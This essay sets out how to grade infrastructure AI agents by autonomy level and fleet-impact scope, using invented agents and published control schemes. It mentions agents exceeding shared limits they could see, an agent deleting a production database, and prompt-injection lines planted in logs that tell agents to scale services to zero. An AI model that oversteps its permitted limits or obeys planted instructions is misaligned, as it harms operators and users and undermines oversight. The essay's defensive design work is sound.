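*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) shows higher autonomy, partly because a product had to reach at least L2 on the scale of user roles to be included. It covers 30 prominent products as they stood at the end of 2025. It places chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. Enterprise agents are at levels 1 to 2 while someone is designing them but at levels 3 to 5 once deployed, so an operator that graded one by watching an engineer set it up would give it too low a level.

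These levels are defined by the user's role, so an L4 product might be only L2 on Google's scale. The grades also rely on public information and correspondence with developers. According to the AI Agent Index, 23 per cent of the companies replied when asked to check their entries, and only 4 of the 30 made substantive comments.

The operator has better evidence about its own agents, because its control plane logs every change and every approval. Suppose agent C made 600 drains last month and the log contains approvals for 594. Even six unapproved drains, 1 per cent of the total, show that the control plane does not reliably enforce L2. The operator should treat agent C as an L3 agent until it has fixed the enforcement.

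The log also shows how long each approval took. If engineers typically approve a drain four seconds after agent C proposes it, they cannot have compared the load on five cells. Drains approved that quickly are no evidence that agent C is ready for L3.

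## Fleet-impact scope: how much of the fleet an agent can change

Two agents at the same autonomy level can change very different amounts of the fleet. One might restart a few servers a day, while the other might change a setting on all 40,000. The operator therefore also records each agent's fleet-impact scope, which is the largest part of the fleet the agent could change before something outside the agent stops it.

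### What scope means, and what it does not

"Fleet-impact scope" is not a standard phrase. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* is part of a guide to reducing the "scope of impact" of failures, probably the closest established phrase after "blast radius". "Scope" alone often means something else. In Malik's network repair system, "scope restriction" is a kind of permission that confines an agent to certain data centres or types of device. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* describes an AWS scale that grades an agent's freedom to act from Scope 1 to Scope 4. A Scope 4 agent starts work without a human request, but its effect on the fleet may still be small if it can only restart one server a day.

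Scope is defined here by what an agent could do, whatever its instructions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states, "Authority, not instruction, defines blast radius." A control-plane rule that limits agent B to restarting one server at a time reduces its scope, but a prompt with the same instruction does not. The operator should also calculate scope as if engineers approved every request, because they may approve requests without checking them and because every L2 agent would otherwise have a scope of zero.

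Scope differs from permission because other limits may stop an agent first, as the rule against a second drain does for agent C.

Fleet-impact scope also differs from the blast radius of one action. The blast radius of a restart is one server and whatever depends on it, while agent B's scope covers all the restarts it could make before someone stops it. One of Malik's safety principles limits how many devices or services a single action may affect. An agent could restart 1,800 servers one by one without breaking that rule, so his design also limits how often agents act and how many devices they affect at once.

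Scope doesn't measure how important each machine is. For example, a single server might hold the list of people allowed to log in to all the others. An agent that can change only that server has a small scope but can still do great harm.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) formalizes part of this idea. Each resource has a blast-radius value between 0 and 1, and each agent has a ceiling on the total it may use up. An agent can reach a resource only if it has permission and the resource's value fits within what remains of its ceiling. If each cell had a value of 0.05 and agent C had a ceiling of 0.10, agent C could drain only two cells, although it has permission for 20. The paper also proves that a sub-agent can never reach more than the agent that started it. But this result applies to each sub-agent individually, so five sub-agents with ceilings of 0.10 each could drain ten cells between them unless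 they shared a budget.

### Five illustrative classes

The invented operator sorts its agents into five classes:

| Class | Largest part the agent could change | Servers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | Nothing | 0 | Agent A, which only reads |
| S1 | Up to 20 servers in one cell | 20 | Agent B, with the limits described below |
| S2 | One cell | 2,000 | Agent C |
| S3 | One region | 10,000 | An agent that rewrites one region's load balancer rules |
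| S4 | More than one region | Up to 40,000 | Agent D |

Another operator would choose other boundaries. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) describes a network of over 12 million devices. Twenty devices would be less than 0.0002 per cent of that network, so S1 could reasonably include more devices there.

Cells and regions are more useful boundaries than round numbers because faults tend to stop at them. AWS compares cells to a ship's watertight compartments. Each cell works independently and shares no state with the others, so if ten cells serve 100 requests and one fails, 90 requests are unaffected.

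### Estimating how many servers an agent could reach

For an agent that changes servers one at a time, the operator can estimate the number from three figures:

N = min(P, r × t)

Here r is the number of servers the agent changes per hour, t is the number of hours until something stops it, and P is the number of servers it has permission to change.

If the control plane allows agent B 20 restarts an hour and someone stops the agent after 30 minutes, it reaches 20 × 0.5 = 10 servers. Without that limit, it might restart one server a second and reach 1,800 in the same half hour. In a full hour at that rate it would reach 3,600, but if it had permission for only one cell, it could reach only the 2,000 servers in that cell.

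The figure of 10 assumes that the control plane spaces restarts three minutes apart. If it instead counts restarts per clock hour, agent B could restart 20 servers just before two o'clock and another 20 just after. That would be 40 servers within minutes, twice the limit for S1.

The operator might take 10 minutes to notice the restarts and 5 more to trace them to agent B. A suspension in the registry may then not take effect for up to another 15 minutes, so blocking agent B at the control plane instead can halve the number of servers it reaches.

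The estimate should assume that engineers are unusually slow to notice a problem. If nobody notices for two hours, even the slow agent B reaches 40 servers. The operator can remove this uncertainty by capping the total number of restarts, for example at 20 before an engineer has to reset the counter. Agent B then reaches at most 20 servers, however long the engineer takes.

Some actions are too fast for anyone to interrupt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* mentions a practitioner's report of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. Similarly, agent D can change every server with one request, so its scope is S4 even if it makes only one request a month. If the control plane applied the change to one cell an hour, and someone stopped it within the first hour, agent D would reach only 2,000 servers. After three hours it would have reached at least three cells, in one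 region or several depending on the order of the cells.

An estimate also goes out of date as an agent takes on more work, because a new category of incident can bring a new tool, which can have a different rate or a wider reach. In Malik's account, the number of incident categories the agents handled alone grew from 12 to 47 in six months. He warns of "authority creep", in which a system gradually acts beyond the area where anyone has tested it.

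### When number and location disagree

The fast agent B could restart 1,800 servers, which is fewer than one cell contains and suggests S2. But if agent B has permission to restart servers anywhere, those 1,800 may be spread across every region, which suggests S4. An even spread would put 450 in each region and 90 in each cell.

Spreading the 1,800 restarts across cells strains capacity less. Each cell loses 4.5 per cent of its servers, which its spare capacity can probably cover, whereas restarting 1,800 servers in one cell would leave it with 200 working servers.

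For stored data, the spread-out case is worse. Suppose the operator keeps three copies of every file, each in a different region, and the restarted servers do not come back. If those servers are all in one cell, at least two copies of every file survive. If they are scattered at random, the chance of losing all three copies of a given file is 0.045 × 0.045 × 0.045, or about 91 in a million. With a billion files, the operator would lose about 91,000. Engineers would also have no unaffected region to move traffic to.

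Location should therefore decide the class, and the registry should give the number of servers beside it, as in "S4, 1,800 servers". The number is needed because location alone can overstate an agent's impact. The slow agent B would also be S4 if its ten restarts could fall in different regions, although ten servers are only 0.025 per cent of the fleet. The operator could accept this label and base approvals on the number. A better solution is to limit agent B to one cell until an engineer has checked the results. The slow agent B would then be S1 and the fast one S2.

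### Reversibility and shared dependencies

A change to fewer servers can cause a greater loss. If each of 1,800 restarts puts a server out of service for 3 minutes, the fleet loses 90 server-hours. If an agent erases ten servers and each takes 12 hours to rebuild, the fleet loses 120 server-hours, before counting any lost data. The registry should therefore record reversibility separately from scope.

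*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures reversibility by the loss that remains after every available repair or refund. In its simulation of agents that buy supplies, the buyer recovers 75 per cent of a purchase on average. The system counts each purchase as a loss of 52 per cent of its value, rather than the average 25 per cent, to allow for recoveries that go badly.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, instead score how easily someone can undo each type of action. Based on 30 past recoveries, they give reversing a configuration change a score of 0.90, a drain 0.20 and a restart 0.10. The low score for restarts is odd as a measure of lasting harm, since a restarted server usually comes back without help. The loss that remains after an action seems a better measure for a fleet.

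Their system, GuardedAct, then combines reversibility r with blast radius B to decide whether an action needs human review:

confidence = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions the model suggests for the incident. GuardedAct carries out an action without review if its score is at least 0.6. Because the score depends on B_max, an action looks safer when the alternatives have a larger blast radius. Suppose the model suggests draining either ten cells or four, and blast radius is proportional to the number of cells. The four-cell drain scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 and goes ahead. If it had been the only suggestion, it would have scored 0.20 and gone to a human. An operator therefore also needs an absolute limit on blast radius.

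Reversibility also affects how to count repeated changes. If engineers approved every request, agent C could drain all 20 cells in a day by draining one, restoring it and moving on to the next, with only one cell out at any moment. The operator can count the largest number of servers affected at once if reversing the change leaves no lasting effects, but otherwise it has to count every server affected over time.

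A small change can have a much larger effect when cells share a dependency. Suppose all five cells in a region rely on one group of 12 login servers. Agent B could restart ten of them without exceeding S1, but users throughout the region would be unable to log in. These cells do not meet AWS's definition, because they share the login servers. The operator should count every server that stops doing its job, whether or not the agent touched it. Agent B is therefore S3 as long as it can restart the login servers. Similarly, agent C is S2 only if the region's other cells can carry the extra traffic.

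Cai and colleagues calculate blast radius by adding up the effects on dependent services:

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s|a)

The sum covers services within three steps of the target in a dependency map. The weight w(s) is a service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s|a) is the fraction of a simulated period in which action a would make that service markedly slower or more prone to errors. Suppose agent B restarts a small database without changing the payment and search services that depend on it. The payment service has a weight of 0.6 and is degraded for half the period, so it adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The search service has a weight of 0.9 and is degraded for a tenth of the period, so it adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The restart scores 0.39 for these two services alone.

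In tests on a small social-network application with a memory leak, a language model acting without these checks often chose a restart whose effects spread through three other services. Its repairs degraded 35 per cent of the previously healthy services. The calculation can include only mapped dependencies, so an operator is most likely to underestimate scope where it has forgotten a dependency. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that maps of fast-changing systems may be incomplete.

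### Meta's scores for actions and assets

Meta scores actions and assets separately to account for importance. An asset is anything an agent can act on, such as a database or a service. Language models examine the company's programming interfaces, command-line tools and code changes, and assign each action a risk score and a category, such as reading or deleting data. Other classifiers score the assets based on the kind of data, such as user or employee data, and how much a particular item matters within that kind.

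In Meta's example, a deleteTable command is dangerous on a table of personnel data but harmless on a table of artificial test data, which anyone can recreate. A score based on the action alone would either block useful work on test data or allow the deletion of personnel records.

Meta then applies rules based on who is acting, what they want to do and to which asset. Some actions, such as creating new identities or increasing their own privileges, are off limits to agents whatever the asset. Agents also may not make any change to certain assets, such as a production database of security controls. In other cases, agents may take a high-risk action on an unimportant asset but not on an important one.

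Neither score counts how many assets an agent changes over time. A single web server is usually unimportant, so the rules might let an agent restart it. The same reasoning would apply to every other web server, so the agent could restart the whole fleet one server at a time. Meta restricts some tools that run one command on millions of servers, but this doesn't catch a long series of narrow actions. An operator therefore needs to consider scope as well as the two scores. Meta has not said how often its classifiers make mistakes.

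### The consequence score

He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, combine several factors in one number. Their system first turns an agent's proposal into a "contract", C, which specifies the target, the conditions that must hold before and after the change, and how to reverse it. It then calculates a consequence score:

R(C) = αB(C) + βP(C) + γD(C) + δI(C) + ηU(C)

- B(C) is blast radius: the resources, services and network zones that the change affects.
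- P(C) is privilege expansion: the additional access that the change requires.
- D(C) is data sensitivity: the risk of exposing personal or regulated data.
- I(C) is irreversibility: the cost and difficulty of undoing the change.
- U(C) is uncertainty: missing measurements or weak evidence.

The Greek letters are weights. Security engineers set them by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with experts' judgements. When the evidence is uncertain, they favour stricter treatment.

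In He and Yu's main example, an agent responding to an outage proposes a firewall rule that would let in traffic on port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. The contract names the firewall group and lists deleting the rule as the way to reverse the change. The system attaches delay measurements, the current firewall settings and the incident ticket. The proposal scores 8.5, which puts it at level L4.

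At that level, several automated validators vote on the proposal, one of them with a security veto, and human operators must sign it. The system then issues a certificate. A separate program, which holds the credentials that the agent lacks, adds the rule only after checking that the certificate is still valid and that the firewall has not changed in the meantime. The security validator would have vetoed a request to open port 22, which is used for remote logins, to the whole internet.

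These levels are easy to misread because higher numbers mean more checks, not more freedom:

| He and Yu's level | Example | Requirement | Can the agent act without a new human decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Diagnostic query | Reading only | It makes no changes |
| L1 | Batch of restarts | A human submits the agent's draft | No |
| L2 | Restart of a program that stores no data | Automated policy checks | Yes |
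| L3 | Adding capacity or reversing a release | Validators vote | Yes |
| L4 | Firewall change, export of logs | Validators vote and humans sign | No |
| L5 | Deletion of audit logs | Prohibited | No |

The agent has the most freedom at L2 and L3. An L4 action here needs human approval, so it would be L2 on Google's scale, where L4 means full autonomy.

He and Yu do not publish the weights, the range of the score or the five values behind 8.5, so nobody else can reproduce the result. They tested a prototype on 500 contracts three experts had labelled. It chose the same set of checks as the experts in 96.8 per cent of cases, and 0.4 per cent of admissions were unsafe. The test ran on one workstation with simulated targets, so it shows that the method can imitate experts' classifications but does not show that it prevents outages.

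A weighted sum can also give a low score to an action with a very large scope. Suppose each term runs from 0 to 10 and has a weight of 0.2. A drain of all 20 cells might score 10 for blast radius, 2 for irreversibility, 1 for uncertainty and 0 for the rest, a total of 2.6. Exporting customer logs from one server might score 1, 4, 10, 10 and 2, a total of 5.4. The drain would receive fewer checks than the export, even though it would stop the whole service. He and Yu's design lets an organisation set stricter checks for certain actions whatever their score, and the invented operator could do this for every S4 action.

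*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) defines expected harm as roughly the probability of a harmful action times its severity times its blast radius, so doubling the blast radius doubles the expected harm. If each step has a probability h of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. With h at 0.1 per cent, this is 9.5 per cent for 100 steps and 18.1 per cent for 200. Doubling the steps therefore slightly less than doubles the probability, although the paper calls this growth faster than linear. It is hard to estimate h because harmful actions are rare and attackers try to make past rates misleading. Scope is easier to establish, since an operator can work it out from permissions and limits without knowing how often the agent makes mistakes.

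### Several agents acting together

Suppose ten agents, each limited to one cell, receive the same false alert and each drains a different cell. Half of the 20 cells are now out of service. If the fleet was running at 60 per cent of capacity, the remaining cells face 120 per cent of the load they can carry. Together the agents had the effect of an S4 agent, although each stayed within S2.

The wording of a drain limit determines how many cells can be out at once. If ten agents each request a drain, a control plane that allows each agent one drain at a time will accept all ten, while one that refuses any drain while another cell is out will accept only one.

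Mohammadi simulated the same problem with 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company's limit on total exposure was $250,000. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy, their total exposure exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit, even though every order was within the agent's own limit. Ten agents stayed within the company's limit, but 1,000 agents reached 48 times the limit. Every run stayed within the limit when the agents used a shared account that rejected any purchase it could not cover. The size of the excess depends on the invented prices and buying rates, but the mechanism would be the same for drains.

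The simulation assumes that agents respond alike to a shared trigger, and there is some evidence that they do. Mohammadi examined public tests in which someone had planted a malicious instruction where agents working on different tasks would read it. On average, 84 per cent of the agents took the same external action. If the operator's ten agents responded to a false alert to the same degree, eight or nine would drain a cell. However, the tests involved attacks rather than false alerts, and agents in operation may have better checks.

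Agents can also cause trouble by working against each other. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) reports tests on a simulated mobile network in which two agents adjusted the same resource limit. The limit stayed stable with one agent but became unstable with two uncoordinated agents, and the instability returned when the load rose again. On a server fleet, agent C might keep draining a cell that a load-balancing agent keeps restoring.

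### Shared limits and staggered action

Telling agents about a shared limit does not ensure that they stay within it. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave teams of three agents a joint allowance of 20 commands. The teams exceeded it in all five runs, typically using about three times the allowance. When the agents could see the current count, they still exceeded the limit in four runs out of five. They never exceeded it when the surrounding software refused the 21st command. That last result was guaranteed by the setup, and five runs are few, but the test shows that agents may ignore a limit they can see.

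A shared limit also has to reserve capacity before an action starts. If ten agents do dry runs at the same time, each finds 20 healthy cells and concludes that its drain is safe. In Mohammadi's design, the system checks the remaining allowance and reserves part of it in a single step, so it checks the next request against what is left. An emergency stop that acts only after losses occur is weaker. In the simulation, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the stop received loss data immediately, but at 2.2 times when the data arrived late.

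Heng suggests that the operator could instead divide the limit among the agents in advance. This avoids a central counter but does not suit drains very well. If the operator can spare one cell per region, ten agents would have to share four drains, and an agent cannot drain 0.4 of a cell. The operator could give each region's single drain to one agent, but then the other agents could not use it even when that agent did not need it.

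Staggering makes the agents act one after another. If the ten agents start 10 minutes apart and an engineer recognises the false alert just before the half hour, they will have drained three cells instead of ten. AWS recommends the same approach for software changes, moving from one compartment to the next so that a fault affects fewer customers. But staggering only prevents drains if someone notices the mistake in time. Otherwise the tenth agent drains its cell after 90 minutes, whereas a shared limit would still stop the agents at four cells.

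Staggering and shared limits both slow the response to a real emergency. If ten cells are overheating, staggering delays the last drain by an hour and a half, and a limit of four blocks six necessary drains until an engineer makes an exception. In Mohammadi's simulation, the shared account let through only 14 per cent of the purchases prompted by the alert. The best arrangement is probably a shared limit for the worst case and staggering below it, with a quick way for an engineer to allow more.

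### One update to many agents

Agents can also go wrong together without a false alert. If the ten draining agents share a prompt, and a team's edit to it makes them mistake routine maintenance for a fault, all ten may start draining cells that day. The edit changes one file, and each agent's entry still shows S2. But the operator should classify the edit by everything the ten agents could do together, which makes it S4.

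The same applies to a new model, because agents built on one model can fail at the same time on the same inputs (*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025). *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation between forecasting agents' errors and found that ten agents with the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

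Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. In the same study, ten agents with different models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. The exact figures from forecasting questions may not apply to drains, but an operator should not assume that a second supplier's model will fail at different times.

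It is safer to update one agent first and wait until it has handled enough incidents before updating the others. A bad prompt can then drain one cell instead of ten. This works only if the operator controls when updates happen. If a supplier replaces the model behind all ten agents overnight, the fleet undergoes an S4 change that the operator didn't choose, so the operator should pin the model version wherever the supplier allows it.

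## Controls that follow from level and scope

An operator can use an agent's level and scope to decide how strictly to control it. Agent D can change all 40,000 servers with one request, for example, so it needs more checks than agent A, which only reads. The argument for matching controls to level and scope has four premises:

1. The registry records each agent's level and scope accurately.
2. Level and scope together predict how much harm the agent could do.
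3. Stricter controls reduce that harm.
4. Uniform controls would cost too much.

The fourth premise is the easiest to support. Suppose agent B restarts 80 servers a day, and the operator requires two engineers to spend three minutes each reviewing every change by any agent. The restarts alone would take eight hours of engineers' time a day, even though most restarts could do little harm. Light controls on every agent would take less time, but they would let agent D change every region without asking anyone. The other premises are harder to support, particularly the third, because many controls depend on a person noticing a bad request.

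### An illustrative matrix

The invented operator could sort its agents like this:

| Level | S0, no changes | S1, up to 20 servers | S2, one cell | S3, one region | S4, several regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Read-only | Error | Error | Error | Error |
| L1 | Read-only | Error | Error | Error | Error |
| L2 | Error | Light | Standard | Strict | Strict |
| L3 | Error | Standard | Strict | Barred | Barred |
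| L4 | Error | Strict | Barred | Barred | Barred |

"Error" means the registry entry must be wrong. An agent at L0 or L1 changes nothing, so its scope must be S0, while an agent at L2 or above can make changes, so its scope must be S1 or higher. These rules exclude 11 of the 25 combinations, and the operator can search the registry for them. An entry with L1 and S3 probably belongs to an agent whose owner has forgotten some of its permissions. "Barred" means the agent is not allowed to run until the operator lowers its level or scope.

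The other four bands carry these controls:

| Control | Read-only | Light | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the agent | Its owner | Its owner and a reviewer from another team | The same two and the on-call lead | The same three and the head of operations |
| Who approves each change | It makes none | One engineer | One engineer at L2, nobody at L3 | Two engineers at L2, nobody at L3 or L4 |
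| Test evidence | 20 checked answers | 20 clean runs | 100 clean runs | 300 clean runs |
| Rate limit | 1,000 searches an hour | 20 servers, then an engineer checks | The same at S1, one cell at a time at S2 | The limit behind its scope, and at most one cell an hour |
| Monitoring | Monthly sample of searches | Weekly sample of changes | Daily sample, and an alert if errors or load rise | Automatic stop if errors rise, with an engineer on watch |
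| Recovery drill | Withdraw its credential once a year | Undo a change once a year | Undo a change every six months | Stop and undo a change every three months |
| Review interval | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1 month |

The figures are judgements, and another operator would choose different ones. The clean runs correspond to failure rates of at most about 14, 3 and 1 per cent respectively, at 95 per cent confidence.

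Agent A (L1, S0) gets the read-only controls. The matrix may understate its risk, because an agent that changes nothing can still collect personal data from logs and put it in a summary that too many people read. The limit on searches helps a little, but the operator also needs to restrict which logs agent A can open.

Agent B (L3, S1) gets the standard controls. Nobody approves its restarts, so its safety depends mostly on the test runs and the cap of 20 servers.

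Agent C (L2, S2) also gets the standard controls. Promotion to L3 would require 300 clean runs and move it to strict controls. Without the rule against a second drain, its scope would be S4 and it could run only at L2 with strict controls.

Agent D (L2, S4) needs strict controls, but it runs too rarely to produce the evidence they require. At one change a month, 300 clean runs would take 25 years. The operator can instead require a dry run of every change and release each change to one cell an hour, so that it takes 20 hours to reach the whole fleet. If the control plane also held the change after each cell until an engineer had checked the result, agent D's scope would fall to S2 and the standard controls would be enough. For an agent that acts rarely, reducing its scope is often more practical than proving it reliable.

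### How published schemes would treat the same agents

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which AWS published in November 2025, separates agency, meaning what an agent may do, from autonomy, meaning how independently it does it. It combines the two into four scopes, in which both rise together from none to limited, high and full. Each scope has controls in six areas, including identity, logging and limits on what the agent may do. In Scope 2, where humans approve every change, approvers log in with multi-factor authentication and their approvals expire. Scope 4 requires a tamper-proof override. AWS expects people to approve less and audit more as agents move to higher scopes.

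AWS acknowledges that an agent may have high agency and low autonomy, but none of its scopes fits such an agent. Agent D can change the whole fleet but waits for approval, so its nearest match is Scope 2, which it would share with agent C. Agent B starts work by itself when a server fails, which puts it in Scope 4. An operator following the matrix would therefore apply the strictest controls to agent B, which can restart 20 servers, and lighter ones to agent D, which can change 40,000.

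Ken Huang, writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, makes a related objection and proposes two axes. One is whether an agent can read, write or do both, and the other is whether its autonomy is low, medium or high. Each position on an axis scores 1, 2 or 3, and the risk score is the product of the two scores.

The scores do not always match Huang's own judgement. His fraud-detection agent, which reads continuously but changes nothing, scores 1 × 3 = 3. An agent that writes but needs approval for every change scores 2 × 1 = 2, yet he considers the fraud-detection agent less risky. Neither axis measures how much of the fleet an agent can change, so agents A, C and D all score 3.

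His detailed controls are more useful for fleets. In one example, an agent that manages server configurations first applies a change to 5 per cent of the machines and continues only after validation. The system reverses the change if the error rate passes 0.1 per cent, and the agent's permission to change production expires after four hours. In the invented fleet, 5 per cent is 2,000 servers, the size of one cell.

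Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points* comes closest to using scope, because it limits autonomy by an action's reversibility and blast radius. An agent may act alone if the action is easy to undo and has a low blast radius. It needs approval if the action is easy to undo but has a medium blast radius, or is hard to undo but has a low one. If the action is hard to undo and has a medium or high blast radius, the agent may only suggest it, and a human carries it out.

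This leaves out actions that are easy to undo but have a high blast radius, such as agent D's change if engineers can quickly restore the old value. Microsoft also lists operations that always need a human, such as changing access roles or making any resource change in production. If a restart counts as a resource change, agent B would have to ask a human too. Microsoft advises organisations to record the level they assign, their reasons, the points where a human must decide and the review cycle. The registry could hold all of these.

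The most recent scheme, from Podala Narasimha's *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), applies to Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs on groups of servers. It classifies tools instead of agents, so an agent with several tools does not need a single level. Agents may observe and propose changes anywhere. They may make changes alone in development, with a notice to humans in staging (the last test environment before release), and only after approval in production. Deletion needs approval in development and staging, and the system refuses it in production. But the scheme counts both a restart of one program and a change to every region as "acting", so agents B, C and D would face the same rule.

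| Scheme | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Nearest to Scope 1 | Scope 4 | Scope 2 | Scope 2 |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Score 3 | Score 9 | Score 3 | Score 3 |
| Microsoft | Acts alone | Acts alone, unless a restart counts as a production change | Approval | No matching row |
| Podala Narasimha, in production | Acts alone | Approval | Approval | Approval |
| Illustrative matrix | Read-only | Standard | Standard | Strict |

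None of the four published schemes singles out agent D for the strictest treatment. The schemes are mainly for security teams or software development, where what an agent may access often matters more than how many machines it could reach.

### Google's gateway and its stop controls

A matrix has no effect until something outside the agent applies it. AWS recommends such fixed controls because nobody can bypass them by manipulating the model. Google uses a gateway called Actus for this. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how Actus handles a request, which a drain by agent C can illustrate.

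Agent C would first choose a tool from a list that Actus has filtered for it. Actus would fill in the missing details and turn the request into a concrete plan. It would then do a dry run, confirm that the drain addresses an open incident, and look for other actions under way. Google's system also checks for spare capacity and applies a global rate limit, whether the request comes from an agent or a person. Afterward, Actus keeps checking the machines to see whether the drain worked.

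Each check catches a different mistake. The dry run would expose a faulty query that selected all 20 cells, and the incident check would stop a drain for a fault that someone had already repaired. But a false alert can lead to a real incident record, so the incident check would not stop ten agents that all acted on the alert. In that case, the operator needs the capacity check and a shared limit.

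Google's engineers also have "Red Button" controls that let them pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission from every agent. Withdrawing L3 still lets agents work with approval, which suits an outage in which engineers distrust the agents' decisions but want their help. A pause is more drastic and may leave a cell half drained. Google requires agents' actions to be easy to interrupt, but its white paper does not report how long a stop takes.

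A single gateway can fail or have a faulty rule, so Podala Narasimha adds a second check in the Kubernetes API server, which receives every request to change the cluster. In his example, an attacker plants a line in a log instructing agents to free capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero copies. If an agent obeys, the gateway rejects the request, and if the gateway is misconfigured, the API server rejects it under its own copy of the rule. The rule has to check the number of copies requested, because using the same tool to scale from ten copies to eight is harmless.

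His design also makes each approval expire and ties it to one exact request, so approval to drain one cell does not cover another. A "circuit breaker" hands the incident to a human if the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same thing, is repeatedly refused, or makes a change that does not improve the original problem. The framework is a design without measured results, and Podala Narasimha concedes that no rule can determine whether a permitted restart is wise.

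### Meta's guardrails and their cost to users

Meta enforces its rules on identity, action and asset at several points. One is the sandbox, a restricted environment where every agent should run. The sandbox can block dangerous commands.

Meta also measures how often these rules interrupt people's work, which it calls "agentic friction". It tracks the daily shares of sessions and turns that meet at least one guardrail (a turn is one exchange between user and agent), the share of users affected, and the share of all actions that the guardrails block. These measures can differ widely. Suppose agents have 1,000 sessions in a day, each with 50 actions, and the guardrails block 500 actions, or 1 per cent of the total. If each block falls in a different session, half of the sessions are affected, which suggests that a rule is too broad. If all 500 fall in ten sessions, only 1 per cent of sessions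 are affected, and the more likely cause is a few agents that keep retrying.

When friction rises above a ceiling, Meta's engineers narrow the rules or build new interfaces that agents can use safely. The friction measurements give some support to the premise that uniform control is too burdensome, although Meta has not published the values. They also do not show whether a guardrail prevented an outage or blocked useful work, so an operator would need to check a sample of the blocked actions by hand.

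Meta plans to test all its guardrails regularly, perhaps daily. If a rule forbids agents to reboot servers with a certain command, the test will run that command on a server outside production and pass only if the command fails. The invented operator could run a similar test each night on two cells that carry no traffic. While one cell is out, the test would use agent C's credential to request a drain of the other. A refusal would confirm that the rule behind agent C's S2 entry works, but the test would not reveal that agent C could reach the same result through a maintenance scheduler. Meta's adversarial agent looks for this kind of route.

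### When the registry is unavailable or wrong

If the control plane reads an agent's limits from the registry, the operator has to decide what happens when the registry does not respond. The safest choice is to refuse changes. In Podala Narasimha's example, the API server rejects an agent's request if it cannot evaluate the policy. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a less strict program that applies people's permission rules to an agent's tools and asks the user when a rule is missing or the program's classifier fails. Asking lets work continue, but it sends extra requests to engineers who may already be dealing with the outage that took down the registry.

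The invented operator could set different rules for each band for when the registry is unavailable. Agents under read-only controls would keep working from a stored copy of their limits. Those under light or standard controls could use a copy up to 5 minutes old, and after that would need an engineer's approval for every change. Agents under strict controls would make no further changes until the registry was available again.

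Engineers' own access and the emergency stop must work without the registry. The operator should also keep copies of the registry in more than one region. If the registry ran in a single cell and that cell failed, agent B could not restart the servers that its own permission depended on.

A wrong entry in a working registry is harder to notice than a registry failure. For example, someone might enter S4 instead of S1 for agent B, and the control plane would raise the agent's limits to match. Fixed limits in the control plane, such as a maximum of one cell out of service per region, should apply whatever the entry contains. A change that tightens a limit can take effect at once, but one that loosens a limit needs a second person's approval.

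If the log shows that an agent has done more than its entry allows, for example by taking two cells out at once, the operator should apply the controls for the larger scope until it finds the cause.

### Where a matrix ranks risks wrongly

Even with accurate entries, a matrix can put agents in the wrong order. Risk matrices sort risks into categories of likelihood and severity. In a 2008 mathematical analysis, the risk analyst Tony Cox concluded that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10 per cent. It may rate very different risks the same, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

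The illustrative matrix has both faults. It rates both an agent that can change 21 servers and one that can change 2,000 as S2. It can also rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose one L3 agent can change 20 servers and makes a harmful change in 1 of every 50 actions, while another can change 2,000 and does so in 1 of every 10,000. If each harmful change affects every server within the agent's scope, the first agent harms 0.4 servers per action on average and the second harms 0.2, but the second gets the stricter controls. An operator might still prefer that order, since losing 2,000 servers at once can stop a service and losing 20 usually cannot.

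The errors are worst when the most severe risks are also the least likely. According to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's article, the matrix can then do worse than a random ranking. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and add up to 0.75, and the matrix rates a risk "medium" if either figure is above 0.5 and "low" if neither is. A risk with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 has an expected loss of 0.065 and is rated medium. A risk with 0.375 for both has an expected loss of about 0.14 and is rated low. Every low-rated risk has an expected loss of at least 0.125 and every medium-rated one has less, so the matrix ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

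An agent fleet may well have this pattern, because a careful operator gives the least freedom to the agents with the largest scope. Agent D could do the most damage, but it makes one change a month and needs approval first, while agent B acts alone many times a day.

The usual reply is to treat the matrix's controls as a minimum and score each action to decide whether to add more. A drain by agent C always needs the standard controls, and during a regional peak the control plane can also require a second approver. A score can never remove controls, so a mistakenly low score cannot weaken the minimum. Scoring also accounts for factors that level and scope omit, such as the importance of a particular server.

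Scoring actions one at a time can miss their combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. If an agent moves a tenth of a cell's traffic elsewhere ten times, the steps together drain the cell, even though each one looks small. The control plane therefore has to score the total change as well as the latest step.

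### Human approval as a control

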